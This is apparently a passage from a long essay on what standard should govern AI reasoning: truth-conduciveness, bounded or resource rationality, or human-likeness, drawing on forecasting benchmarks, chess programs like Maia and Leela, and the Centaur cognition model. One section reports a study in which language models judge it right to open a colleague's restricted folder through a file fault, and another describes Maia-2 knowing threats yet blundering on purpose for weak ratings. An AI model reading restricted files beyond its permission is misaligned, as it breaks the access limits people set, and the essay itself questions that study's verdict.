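Both the score and the argument assume that a reasoner should care about being accurate. The American philosopher W. V. Quine treated accuracy as a goal like any other. *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality* (2013) quotes him describing the study of how people ought to form beliefs as "the technology of truth-seeking". Quine thought a reasoner who wants the truth can work out how to reason, just as an engineer who knows what a bridge is for can work out how to build it. Thomas Kelly objected that people can be rational without having that goal. Someone who doesn't want to know how a film ends, but overhears the ending from a friend who has seen it, still has good reason to believe it.

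The philosopher Gerhard Schurz gives truth a more central place. In *Truth-conduciveness as the primary epistemic justification of normative systems of reasoning* (Schurz, 2011), a reply to Elqayam and Evans, he argued that norms of reasoning should be justified mainly by how well they lead to true beliefs, rather than by intuition or authority. In *Cognitive success* (Schurz, 2014), he explained why nearly everyone should want norms that do this. Choosing between acts requires predicting what each will lead to, so better predictions usually bring better results, whatever a person's aims. Environmentalists, warriors and taxi drivers therefore don't need different kinds of rationality.

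This account still relies on intuitions about which goals are worth having, but it doesn't allow intuitions about which rules of reasoning are correct, so Schurz rejects Cohen's view. Goodman's test seemed to justify Henry Coppée's rule about dice, but the rule does badly on this one. However comfortable Coppée was with the rule, anyone who used it to predict throws of a fair die would find that the overdue face came up no more often than the others.

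The two answers to the medical question can be compared in the same way. Of the 5,095 people who test positive, 100 have the disease. A doctor who tells everyone who tests positive that their chance of having the disease is 95% has an average squared error of about 0.885, when only the probability given to illness is scored. A doctor who says 2% has an average squared error of about 0.019.

Schurz admits one large exception. Some beliefs help people whether or not they are true, as when a patient sleeps better after taking a pill that contains no drug. Schurz thinks a habit of testing beliefs is worth the loss of such benefits. The exception probably matters less for a medical AI's own estimates, since the system doesn't benefit from optimism as a patient does, but it could matter for what the system tells a patient. Schurz's argument is incomplete as a reply to Kelly. It explains why people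 should usually want accurate beliefs, but the person who overheard the ending has reason to believe what they heard even though the belief is of no use to them.

### Judging machines by their results

If the standard is independent of human practice, developers should judge a machine by whether its answers are right, not by whether a person would have reached them in the same way. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was an early example of how much these two tests can differ. It learned first from the moves of human experts and then by playing against itself. Silver (2016) described the second stage as a shift from predicting moves accurately towards "the correct goal of winning games".

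A year later DeepMind left out the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and learned by playing itself. For comparison, they also trained a network on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one became the stronger player within the first day of training. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo Zero then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion. A developer who chose between the two networks by how often they agreed with professionals would have chosen the weaker player.

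People invented Go and decided what counts as winning, but after that they could not choose which moves win. Go is an unusually easy case because every game ends with a winner and the rules never change.

Mathematics also has a clear test, and in October 2026 AI passed it on a question that many specialists had expected to have the opposite answer. The question concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be met together, where each condition requires at least one of three things to hold. With n yes-or-no variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was that for some fixed number c greater than 0, every algorithm, however clever, would need at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases.

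OpenAI's AI refuted this hypothesis. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow explains that the new algorithm runs in roughly 2 to the power of a constant times n × log log n / √(log n). The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any positive constant c, the exponent is less than cn once n is large enough. OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. That proof gives a slightly weaker bound, which still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic released its own paper, and two researchers posted simpler proofs.

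An AI trained to match expert opinion would probably have backed the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces two-year-old notes on why people believed several similar conjectures. One reason was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and found none, which the notes call worth mentioning but "not mathematical evidence". These failed searches were a sensible reason to doubt that a fast algorithm existed, but they couldn't outweigh a proof.

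A proof can also be judged separately from whatever produced it. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts earlier that October, its AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it tried, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). A mathematician who was wrong that often would lose people's trust, but the failures do not make a proof that passes the check any less valid. Someone still has to judge whether the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians were asking about.

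Some mathematicians complained that OpenAI's proofs were badly written. Fortnow replied in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that early versions of human proofs are often badly written too. As a graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours checking every step of a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind it, and Fortnow had none. People want more from a proof than correctness, and whether a proof helps readers understand depends partly on the readers. The case for a standard independent of human practice is therefore stronger for correctness than for explanation.

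Most questions don't have a proof either way, but many do have an outcome. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting bots on Metaculus, a website for predictions. For a yes-or-no question that turns out yes, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the bots gave an event a 60% chance and the professionals gave it 80%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6 / 0.8), or about −29. If it doesn't, the comparison is between 40% and 20%, and the bots score about +69. This is a proper score too, and it is especially hard on people who are confident and wrong.

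The professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by about 20 points, which roughly means that the bots gave 18% less probability to what actually happened. The best individual forecasters still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals outscored every bot.

Human practice still influenced how some of the bots worked. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, Metaculus told its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. This advice comes from human experience and may well help the bots, but it is good advice only if it improves their forecasts, which Metaculus can test by running bots with and without it.

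Forecasting scores can mislead when a machine can copy other forecasts. ForecastBench, another comparison, measures AI systems against superforecasters, people chosen for their excellent records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the machines had probably caught up. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that nobody had established whether the top systems were making their own forecasts or combining prices from prediction markets. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. A copied forecast can be accurate and useful, but its score is a poor guide to how well the system will forecast on questions that no market covers. In its spring comparison, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, which prevented the most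 direct kind of copying.

### What consistency leaves open

Consistent beliefs can be far from the truth. If a doctor says that a patient is 95% likely to be ill and 5% likely to be healthy, those credences add up to 100%, and no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from them. They are inconsistent only if the doctor also accepts the base rate and the test's error rate, and a doctor who insisted on a high enough base rate would still be consistent.

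Schurz's test does count against this doctor, whose estimates would be far too high for real patients. So the independent standard has to include learning from evidence as well as consistency, but a general rule for learning is much harder to find. Schurz says that outside mathematics deduction is of almost no use without induction, the step from observed cases to new ones, and that no method of induction is best in every environment. A method that works well for the weather may do badly in a stock market, where other people are trying to profit from the same patterns. The facts of each environment still decide which method works there, so human opinion does not become the standard. But fewer rules apply to every reasoner than the phrase "logic and probability" might suggest, even before anyone has to choose between rival systems of logic.

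Consistency also places very few limits on what a reasoner values. A medical AI that cared only about a clinic's income could recommend a useless scan to every patient and still obey expected utility theory. Schurz accepts that reasoning from ends to means can't supply the final ends, which have to come from outside science, for instance from politicians or society. Some philosophers think moral principles are also independent of human practice and would have AI follow them, but neither the tickets nor the Brier score can show which principles those are.

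Another problem is that the standard can require knowledge that nobody has. The strictest version of the probability axioms requires full confidence in every necessary truth, and mathematical truths are usually thought to be necessary. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, so in 1999 the strict axioms already required everyone to be certain that it was false, though no one then had good grounds for certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that an intermediate credence can be more reasonable in such cases, since it reflects the evidence a person has. A defender can say that the axioms describe an ideal reasoner who has already done all the mathematics, but then they are not much help to a reasoner who hasn't.

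Exact calculation can be impractical even when all the facts are available. A full table of probabilities for 100 yes-or-no variables has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. At a billion entries a second, a computer would need about 40 trillion years to read them all. Often, far fewer numbers can describe the whole table. For example, 800 are enough if each variable depends directly on no more than three others, though calculating with them can still take too long.

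Defenders reply that people can use a standard without being able to meet it. They can find out which of two approximate methods gives better forecasts without filling in the table, because they can calculate the Brier score from the forecasts and outcomes alone. This is a good reply for ranking methods by accuracy, but it doesn't settle which one to use when the more accurate method takes a week and a patient needs an answer today.

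## The view that the standard depends on the reasoner's limits and surroundings

Some psychologists and computer scientists think a method that is too slow to use isn't the right standard, however accurate it is. On their view, a person and a machine with the same evidence and goal may have to reason differently because they have different amounts of time and computing power.

### From "good enough" to the best program for a machine

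Herbert Simon, who helped write the General Problem Solver, began this line of work in the 1950s. Economists assumed that people choose the best option, and Simon objected that people have little time and limited ability to deliberate. Reasoning sensibly within such limits became known as bounded rationality. Simon's best-known example is satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe someone who can pick one of seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75 whatever happens, so this person takes it without looking at the other five.

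Satisficing doesn't say how good is good enough, or whether another method would have done better for the same effort. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), proposed a stricter standard for machines. A chess program that followed every line of play to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock. Since no real computer can play perfectly, Russell and Subramanian look for the program that does best on a given computer:

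best program = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

Here M is the machine, E is the range of situations it may face, and V is the average value of the outcomes when M runs the program l in those situations. "Argmax" means the program with the highest V. Russell and Subramanian call a machine that runs this program bounded-optimal.

A machine can always meet this standard. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a computer with 8 megabytes of memory. It can hold a huge but finite number of programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results in chess tournaments. The designers may still be unable to find that program, and Russell and Subramanian do not identify it.

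They also show that the best program depends on whether the deadline is fixed or random. Suppose a machine has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is exactly 10 seconds away, the machine should run the slowest procedure, for a value of 0.7. But suppose the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in those 10 seconds, as it might for a mail sorter that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. The slowest procedure then has only a 30% chance of finishing, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one is better, with an expected value of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

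A machine could instead calculate before each decision how long to think, but that calculation also takes time and may be harder than the decision itself. Russell and Subramanian avoid this problem by comparing whole programs, which designers can do in advance.

### Subtracting the cost of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths apply the same idea to people and call it resource-rational analysis. The best procedure h is the one with the highest

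V(h) = E[utility of the result of h] − E[cost of carrying out h]

where E means the expected value. The cost includes the time and attention that a person could have spent on other decisions. Lieder and Griffiths don't think people do this sum in their heads. They think evolution and experience have mostly done the work already, by leaving people with rules of thumb that score well on it.

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, used this approach to study how many possibilities a person should consider before acting. Suppose a driver is choosing between a bridge and a tunnel. Each time the driver imagines the traffic, this "sample" favours the better route with probability 0.7. The driver fixes the number of samples in advance and goes with the majority. The right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing, and each sample reduces the payoff by 0.5. A single sample is worth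 7 − 0.5 = 6.5 on average. Three samples give the right answer with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, so they are worth 7.84 − 1.5 = 6.34, slightly less than one sample.

| Samples | Chance of choosing right | Net value at 0.5 a sample | Net value at 0.1 a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 70% | 6.50 | 6.90 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 6.34 | 7.54 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 5.87 | 7.87 |
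| 9 | 90.1% | 4.51 | 8.11 |
| 11 | 92.2% | 3.72 | 8.12 |
| 13 | 93.8% | 2.88 | 8.08 |

The table leaves out even numbers of samples because they can produce ties and never do better than the odd number just below. The best number of samples is 1 at a cost of 0.5 per sample, 11 at 0.1, and 53 at 0.001. With 53 samples, the answer is right more than 99% of the time. If the cost per sample is 0.5 for a person and 0.001 for a computer, then by this formula a quick guess is best for the person and a long calculation for the computer.

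Vul and colleagues judge whether a sample is worth taking by considering the other decisions a person could have made in the same time. If someone has 100 seconds to make choices that take a second each and pay $1 when right, guessing every time earns $50 on average. If a sample also takes a second, someone who samples once before each choice can make only 50 choices, and can't earn more than $50 even by getting them all right. The best plan is then to guess without sampling. When a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, taking a single sample is best as long as acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling.

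The best number of samples also depends on which procedures the reasoner can use. In the traffic example, a driver who keeps sampling until one route is two samples ahead will be right 84.5% of the time, using about 3.4 samples on average. With 0.5 deducted per sample, this plan is worth 6.72, compared with 6.5 for taking one sample. One sample is therefore best only among plans that fix the number in advance.

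### Why a simple rule can predict better

In the driver's case, more thinking always improves the choice, and the only reason to stop is the time and effort it takes. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues claim that a simple rule can be more accurate than a complicated one even when thinking takes no time or effort. They call their approach ecological rationality because it judges a rule by how well it fits the environment in which someone uses it.

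Someone using the take-the-best rule to guess which of two cities has more people starts with the most reliable clue, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. If only one city has a team, they choose it and ignore all other clues. If both cities have a team or neither does, they go on to the next most reliable clue.

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested the take-the-best rule on 20 real data sets, on subjects such as school dropout rates and house prices. They compared it with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every clue a weight and adds them up. On the data used to set up the methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new data, regression was right 68% of the time and take-the-best 71%, although take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues per comparison and regression used 7.7.

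Statisticians explain such results by dividing a method's error into two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Statistical bias, unlike cognitive bias, is how far a method's average estimate is from the truth. Variance is how much the estimates vary when the method learns from different batches of data. Suppose the average wait at a clinic is 32 minutes, and individual waits have a standard deviation of 10 minutes. A receptionist who always says "30 minutes" has a bias of 2 and no variance, so the squared error is 4. Averaging the waits of n patients has no bias but a variance of 100/n, so the expected squared error is 10 with ten patients, 4 with 25 and 1 with 100. The receptionist's rule is biased, but it has a lower expected error than the average when there are records for fewer than 25 patients.

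Regression estimates a weight for every clue, and with few data some of those weights reflect chance patterns in the sample. Simple rules are less exposed to this problem because they require fewer estimates. Simsek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, studied three families of simple rules on 63 data sets and found that a handful of examples was enough for substantial progress.

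Simple rules are not always better. Take-the-best beat regression by three percentage points, and regression would often overtake it given enough data. A computer can also test both methods on data it has held back and keep whichever predicts better. Developers therefore have good reason to test simple rules, especially when there are few past cases, as with a rare disease, but little reason to use a rule just because people use it.

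### What a person can do and what a machine can do

Many philosophers accept that "ought implies can", a principle usually associated with Immanuel Kant. It says that someone ought to do something only if they are able to do it. Nobody can fill in a table with 2¹⁰⁰ entries, so under this principle nobody is obliged to. Russell and Subramanian object to perfect rationality on similar grounds, because it sets requirements that no program could meet.

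What a reasoner can do varies a great deal. A busy doctor may be unable to apply Bayes' rule in their head, but that excuse doesn't apply to a computer. It may not apply to the doctor either if they have a computer to consult.

Defenders of an independent standard can accept the principle but say it concerns what to expect of people, not which answer is right. A rushed doctor may not be to blame for putting a patient's chance of being ill at 95%, but the correct figure is still 2%.

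Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that much of what seems typical of intelligence is really a response to three limits that machines need not share:

- **Time.** A person has to learn everything in less than a million hours of experience. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from more than 400 billion tokens of text, which would take over 5,000 years to say aloud without a break. People therefore need strong expectations about how the world works before they have much data. A machine can often just have more data.
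- **Computation.** Each person has one brain of fixed capacity, and has to break hard problems into smaller ones. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube use about 50 moves and aim for intermediate goals, such as finishing one side. Twenty moves are always enough, but the shortest solutions have little structure that a person could learn.
- **Communication.** People can't copy what they know into another brain, so they need language and teaching. One machine can pass what it has learned directly to another.

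If Griffiths is right, working towards intermediate goals is good reasoning for people because of the limits of their brains, and a machine that skips those goals isn't making a mistake. Some machines face similar limits. Griffiths's example is a space probe with little power and a slow connection to Earth, which would have to learn quickly and decide for itself.

Language models have limits too. *Less is More* (2025) points out that they need heavy parallel computing to run fast and that training them can take weeks. A long chain of reasoning also costs money and keeps the user waiting. The formula therefore still applies to them, but the resources it accounts for differ from a person's.

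### Whether the formula can excuse anything

In the traffic example, an analyst can also work backwards from the number of samples a driver takes to what each sample must have cost: 0.5 if the driver takes one, or 0.1 if the driver takes eleven. An analyst who is free to choose the cost can make almost any amount of thinking look optimal.

Critics raised this problem in commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths's article. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs objected that the limit is time in one study, memory in another and attention in a third, and that nothing restricts what counts as a limit. They prefer a single limit for every study, a cap on how much information the mind can carry. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus were harsher, arguing that the claim means nothing when taken to the extreme, because whatever a brain does is limited by how it is built. They also pointed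 out that people drive drunk, die taking selfies and forget to pull the ripcord of a parachute, none of which looks like a sensible way to save effort.

Lieder and Griffiths agree that researchers should measure the limits separately, for instance with tests of memory or processing speed, and should check a model against results it wasn't built to explain. They admit that this is difficult and that their models can be hard to refute in practice. They reply to Davis and Marcus that a good procedure only has to do well on average across the situations a person is adapted to, so occasional disasters don't prove it bad. They add that human memory may suit the environments in which people evolved better than it suits the twenty-first century. That may be true, but it means the analyst has to choose an environment as well as how heavily to weigh the time and effort of computation.

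The approach doesn't always excuse people's errors, however. In experiments where participants judge which way dots on a screen are moving and try to earn as much as possible per second, they tend to collect more evidence than the best strategy requires. Thorstad (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, applies bounded rationality to AI and defends several supposed biases of language models, but concludes that their framing effects are real and undesirable.

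This objection is less serious for machines. Developers can measure a procedure's running time and electricity use before they see what it decides. They still have to put a value on a right answer, and a developer who wants to justify a cheap product could set that value too low.

### Where the goal comes from

A procedure can suit its environment perfectly and still serve a bad goal. In Russell and Subramanian's theory, the designer supplies the utility function, so a medical AI built only to maximize a clinic's income could be bounded-optimal. Evolution is no better as a source of goals, because even if it shaped human reasoning to help people survive and have children, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to have as many children as possible.

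Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, accepts resource rationality as a research method but doubts that it is a standard anyone ought to meet. Lieder and Griffiths seem undecided. They write that they are not proposing a new standard for judging people, but elsewhere call resource rationality "a more realistic normative standard". Colombo asks what would give such a standard its authority. The Dutch book and accuracy arguments might, but it isn't obvious that they still work once thinking takes time and effort. If the authority comes from fitting an environment, someone has to show that the recommended strategies help people survive or live well.

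Lieder and Griffiths reply that their view gets its authority from expected utility theory, because a resource-rational mind gets as much utility in the long run as its abilities allow. This is reasonable, but it makes their view less of a rival to the standard picture than it first appears. Their view applies expected utility theory to ways of thinking as well as to acts, and like that theory, it does not specify the utilities.

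### Rules and bargains for language models

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) starts from contractualism, the moral theory that people should act on terms that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. It scores an agreement by multiplying each person's gains. A deal that gives two people gains of 6 and 2 scores 12, while one that gives them 4 each scores 16, so the even deal is better by this measure, although both deals add up to 8.

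Getting everyone to negotiate is usually impossible, so Levine and colleagues want an AI to choose among shortcuts. It might follow an existing rule, ask what would happen if everybody did the same, or simulate the negotiation. It should pick the method m with the highest

E[Π Δu(i) − C(m)]

where Δu(i) is what person i gains, Π means "multiply over all the people affected", and C(m) is the cost of using the method. This has a technical problem that Levine and colleagues don't discuss. Doubling the numbers on one person's utility scale doesn't change which deal has the highest product, but it doubles the products, 12 and 16, to 24 and 32. A method that costs 6 more and finds the better deal is then worth using, when before it wasn't. The formula needs a common scale for people's gains and the cost of computing, much as utilitarianism needs one for comparing people.

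Levine and colleagues tested the idea on four language models, using 120 easy and 120 hard cases. In one hard case, an AI research assistant needs a figure for a $1 million grant application. The figure is in a colleague's restricted folder, the colleague is unreachable, and a temporary fault has left the file readable. In the easy version, the folder holds confidential genetic data, and the figure would save someone only about 15 minutes on a footnote.

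Models told to follow obvious rules used few tokens and did well on the easy cases but badly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but used the most tokens. Models told to apply a rule when the case was ordinary or the stakes were low, and to simulate a negotiation otherwise, had results in between. They were highly accurate on the easy cases and used fewer tokens than models told always to simulate a negotiation. This mixed approach helped most with o4-mini, the smallest model.

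The experiment is good evidence that instructions can make a model spend more effort on unusual cases, but much weaker evidence that the models reached the right moral answers. Levine and colleagues set the correct answers themselves, based on mutual benefit, and in every hard case the correct answer was to break the rule. The negotiation instructions were to aim for mutual benefit and ignore other ideas about morality, so a high score mostly shows that the models applied the same test that was used to mark them.

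Those instructions also told the models to assume that their answer would not necessarily set a precedent. But a rule about private folders is valuable partly because people can rely on it without guessing what an assistant will decide is good for them. Each exception makes the rule less reliable, and counting that loss could change the correct answer in some of the hard cases.

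## The view that the standard depends on the machine's job

People who rely on an assistant need to predict what it will do, which can favor human-like reasoning even when another method would score better. On the fourth view, the only reasons to make a machine human-like are ones like this, which come from its job. Human-likeness helps with some jobs and hinders others, so how a machine should reason depends on what it is for.

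In *Normative and Descriptive Rationality*, Tarek Besold and Sara Uckelman argue more broadly that the standard for any AI that aims at human-level intelligence is human reasoning as it is, mistakes included. They write that before we call a machine rational, we want it to reason "as we do rather than as we ought".

They first reject the usual definition in AI, on which a rational machine maximizes expected utility. They argue that if maximizing utility is also the test of acting ethically, nothing could act rationally but unethically. They therefore call such a machine "ethical" and reserve "rational" for something broader. This seems to conflate maximizing utility with acting ethically. The medical AI that recommends useless scans to raise a clinic's income can be rational by the usual definition, but it is hardly ethical.

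Besold and Uckelman first argue that people are more comfortable with machines that reason in familiar ways. People fear agents that behave unpredictably, and a machine that is almost human but slightly off may also disturb them, a reaction the roboticist Masahiro Mori called the uncanny valley. Because people often reason badly, Besold and Uckelman say, a perfectly rational machine would provoke this reaction almost at once, though they admit in a footnote that the evidence for the uncanny valley is inconsistent. They add that people have to understand a machine to work with it, and that human beings are the only example of rationality that everyone accepts.

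Familiarity and comprehensibility are good reasons to give a machine human habits, but only if someone has to deal with its reasoning. Besold and Uckelman more or less accept this when they set aside the pocket calculator, because nobody cares how it gets its answers as long as they are correct. They also set aside programs that aim at mathematically ideal reasoning, though they concede that this exception is more awkward. The remaining machines are mainly those that people want to be human-like, so it is unsurprising that human reasoning is the standard for them.

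The argument from the only agreed example is weaker. An example proves that something is possible but doesn't show which of its features matter, and the human example includes the Harvard doctors, most of whom got the question wrong. Besold and Uckelman themselves see no reason in principle why AI must copy people. They remark that there is no urgent need for more agents with human abilities, since we can create those "through natural means".

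The remaining case for human-like reasoning is conditional. If a machine's job requires it to resemble people or make sense to them, its designers ought to make it human-like, where "ought" gives advice about the means to an end.

### Predicting and imitating people

In chess, playing well and playing like a person are very different jobs. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) measured how often programs chose the same moves as people in online games. They grouped the games by player rating, from 1100 to 1900, on a site where the average was 1525. Stockfish, the champion program at the time, matched at most 41.1% of the moves. Leela, which learned by playing itself as AlphaGo Zero did, matched at most 46.0%.

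McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained a network like Leela's on human games instead, using 12 million games for each of nine rating levels. The versions of this program, Maia, that they describe in detail reached peak accuracies of 50.8% to 52.9% in predicting human moves. Each was most accurate for players close to the level it had trained on.

Websites usually weaken Stockfish for human opponents by limiting how far ahead it can search, which is the kind of computational limit that bounded rationality is about. But the versions that searched deepest were the best predictors of players' moves at almost every level, including weak ones, so a shallower search doesn't reproduce the limits human players work under. Searching ahead also made Maia 5 to 10 percentage points worse at predicting human moves, although search is crucial to Leela's strength.

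*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses one network design both to predict human moves and to play strong chess. Training it on human games produced Maia-3, which matches 57.1% of human moves on a newer set of positions, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia programs. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on modelling individual players, describes Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves. When trained on games that Leela played against itself, the same design raised Leela's rating by more than 100 points and helped it beat Stockfish in major tournaments.

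A program may make a beginner's mistakes for different reasons than a beginner does. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a version of Maia that takes the player's rating as an input. They collected more than a million positions in which it blunders when told the player is weak but finds the best move when told the player is strong. They then trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating.

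Jiao and colleagues also retrained only the network's last layer, which turns this internal activity into a move. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The internal activity evidently already contained much of the information needed to avoid the blunders. Nobody has run the same test on human beginners, who may also notice threats that they fail to act on. Such a program could still serve as a practice opponent, but a teacher who used it to find out what a student doesn't know could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

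Psychologists have built a similar imitator for choices in experiments. In 2025 Binz, Akata and colleagues, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, introduced Centaur, a version of the language model Llama that they trained further on 160 experiments. The data contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, all described in words. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest, using the score

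score = −average of ln(probability given to the choice the person made)

Centaur scored 0.44, where lower is better, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for the specialized models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. At these scores, the models typically assigned probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57%, respectively, to the choice the person made. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment.

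In another test, Centaur predicted how players would behave in simple economic games. It was right 64% of the time about human players but only 35% about artificial ones. The second figure would be a poor result for most forecasting systems, but Binz and colleagues count it as a success because people in the original study had the same difficulty.

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than producing a whole series of human-like choices. Suppose someone in an experiment with 100 rounds switches options once, when the payoffs change. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice gets 98 of the 99 later rounds right, but it never switches when it plays by itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) uses a similar example and reports that Centaur predicts well but generates behaviour that differs systematically from human data. Binz and colleagues had found a good match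 when they let Centaur play by itself in three types of experiment, so how closely its behaviour resembles people's may depend on the task. According to Science (2025), critics also noted that Centaur can recall more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times.

Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur's supporters infer that it is human-like because its behaviour matches people's, without comparing how the model and a person produce that behaviour. These objections are serious if the job is to explain human thought, but matter much less to a researcher who wants to try out an experiment on simulated participants before paying real ones.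 The finding about generated behaviour is a serious problem for that job, however.

### Working with people

People who work with a machine need to follow what it is doing and take over when necessary. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, studied this with teams of two chess programs, one strong and one weak. Before each move, a coin toss decided which partner made it, and the partners couldn't consult. The weak partner was a Maia program trained on games by players rated 1100, about the 20th percentile.

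One of the strong programs looked a move ahead for each side and allowed for the chance that a weak player would make the next move. Its team took 66.5% of the points against a team led by Leela, although the same program took only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. Replacing the strong partner with a second copy of Maia brought no such advantage, so playing more like the weak partner was not enough. The successful programs took their partner's likely mistakes into account without having to make the same mistakes. However, all the partners were programs, and people might adapt to a strong partner in ways that Maia can't.

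People also have to decide when to rely on a machine. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people guess what else a model can do after seeing it get a question right or wrong. They collected about 19,000 such judgements across 79 tasks. The judgements followed regular patterns that the models' abilities often didn't match. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them.

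Suppose, for example, that a right answer gains 1 unit and a wrong one loses 9, so a model is worth using only where it is right more than 90% of the time. People who see a weak model fail at easy questions will not use it and will lose nothing. They trust a stronger model more, so they also use it for questions on which it is right 80% of the time, where the average result is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 unit per question. A more human pattern of strengths and weaknesses would reduce this problem, but so would reliable warnings when the model was likely to be wrong. The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may have different gaps.

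Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022), in *BIASeD*, go further and propose AI systems that model, understand and "possibly replicate" human cognitive biases. They list 20 biases and suggest uses for many of them. For instance, people might trust a system more if it recommends small changes, because they tend to prefer things as they are. *BIASeD* also cites a spam filter with two biases borrowed from human learning, which beat other methods when training data were scarce and unrepresentative.

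The proposal combines several aims. If a bias helps a spam filter sort mail correctly, the filter should have it whether or not people do. A medical AI that predicts a doctor's mistaken answer of 95% can explain the problem in counts of people, but one that makes the same mistake doesn't help. A system that recommends small changes to win trust may recommend the wrong treatment, and more trust would be good only if the system deserved it. Gulati and colleagues mostly offer questions for research.

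### Caution about unfamiliar minds

Unfamiliarity can also be a reason for caution. Anthropic gives this reason in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude language models. There are a great many possible kinds of mind, and people have experience with human-like ones but very little with others, so Anthropic would rather not go further from the human kind than it needs to.

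The constitution therefore asks Claude, as a strong default, to keep its ethics within values recognized and endorsed in deep strands of human ethical tradition. If an argument's conclusion seriously conflicts with those values, Claude should suspect the argument, however convincing it seems. Under this default, Claude may still explore unusual moral ideas in discussion, but its conduct should stay conventional.

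This is a reason for caution while people can't reliably check a machine's moral reasoning, and it doesn't require human ethics to be correct. The drawback is that a machine that kept to conventional conduct would have gone along with slavery in the many societies where most people once accepted it. Anthropic's appeal to deep strands of tradition leaves some room to criticize accepted practices, because opponents of slavery also drew on old religious and moral ideas, but someone has to decide which strands are deep.

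Familiar conduct may also be less reassuring than it seems. Maia-2 plays chess like a beginner even though its network represents threats that its moves ignore. A language model could likewise give ordinary moral answers by an unfamiliar process, and its answers in familiar cases would then be weaker evidence of what it would do in new ones. This is a reason to examine the process as well as the answers, but not to make the model's conduct stranger.

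### Asking who is likely to be chosen and who should be

The same machine may have to describe human decisions in one task and make better ones in the next. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, tested whether language models treat these as different jobs. They wrote 697 scenarios about hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and online content moderation. Each has two candidates with identical qualifications: candidate A, who is from a historically privileged group and is usually a white man, and candidate B, who is from one or more disadvantaged groups and might be a black working-class woman.

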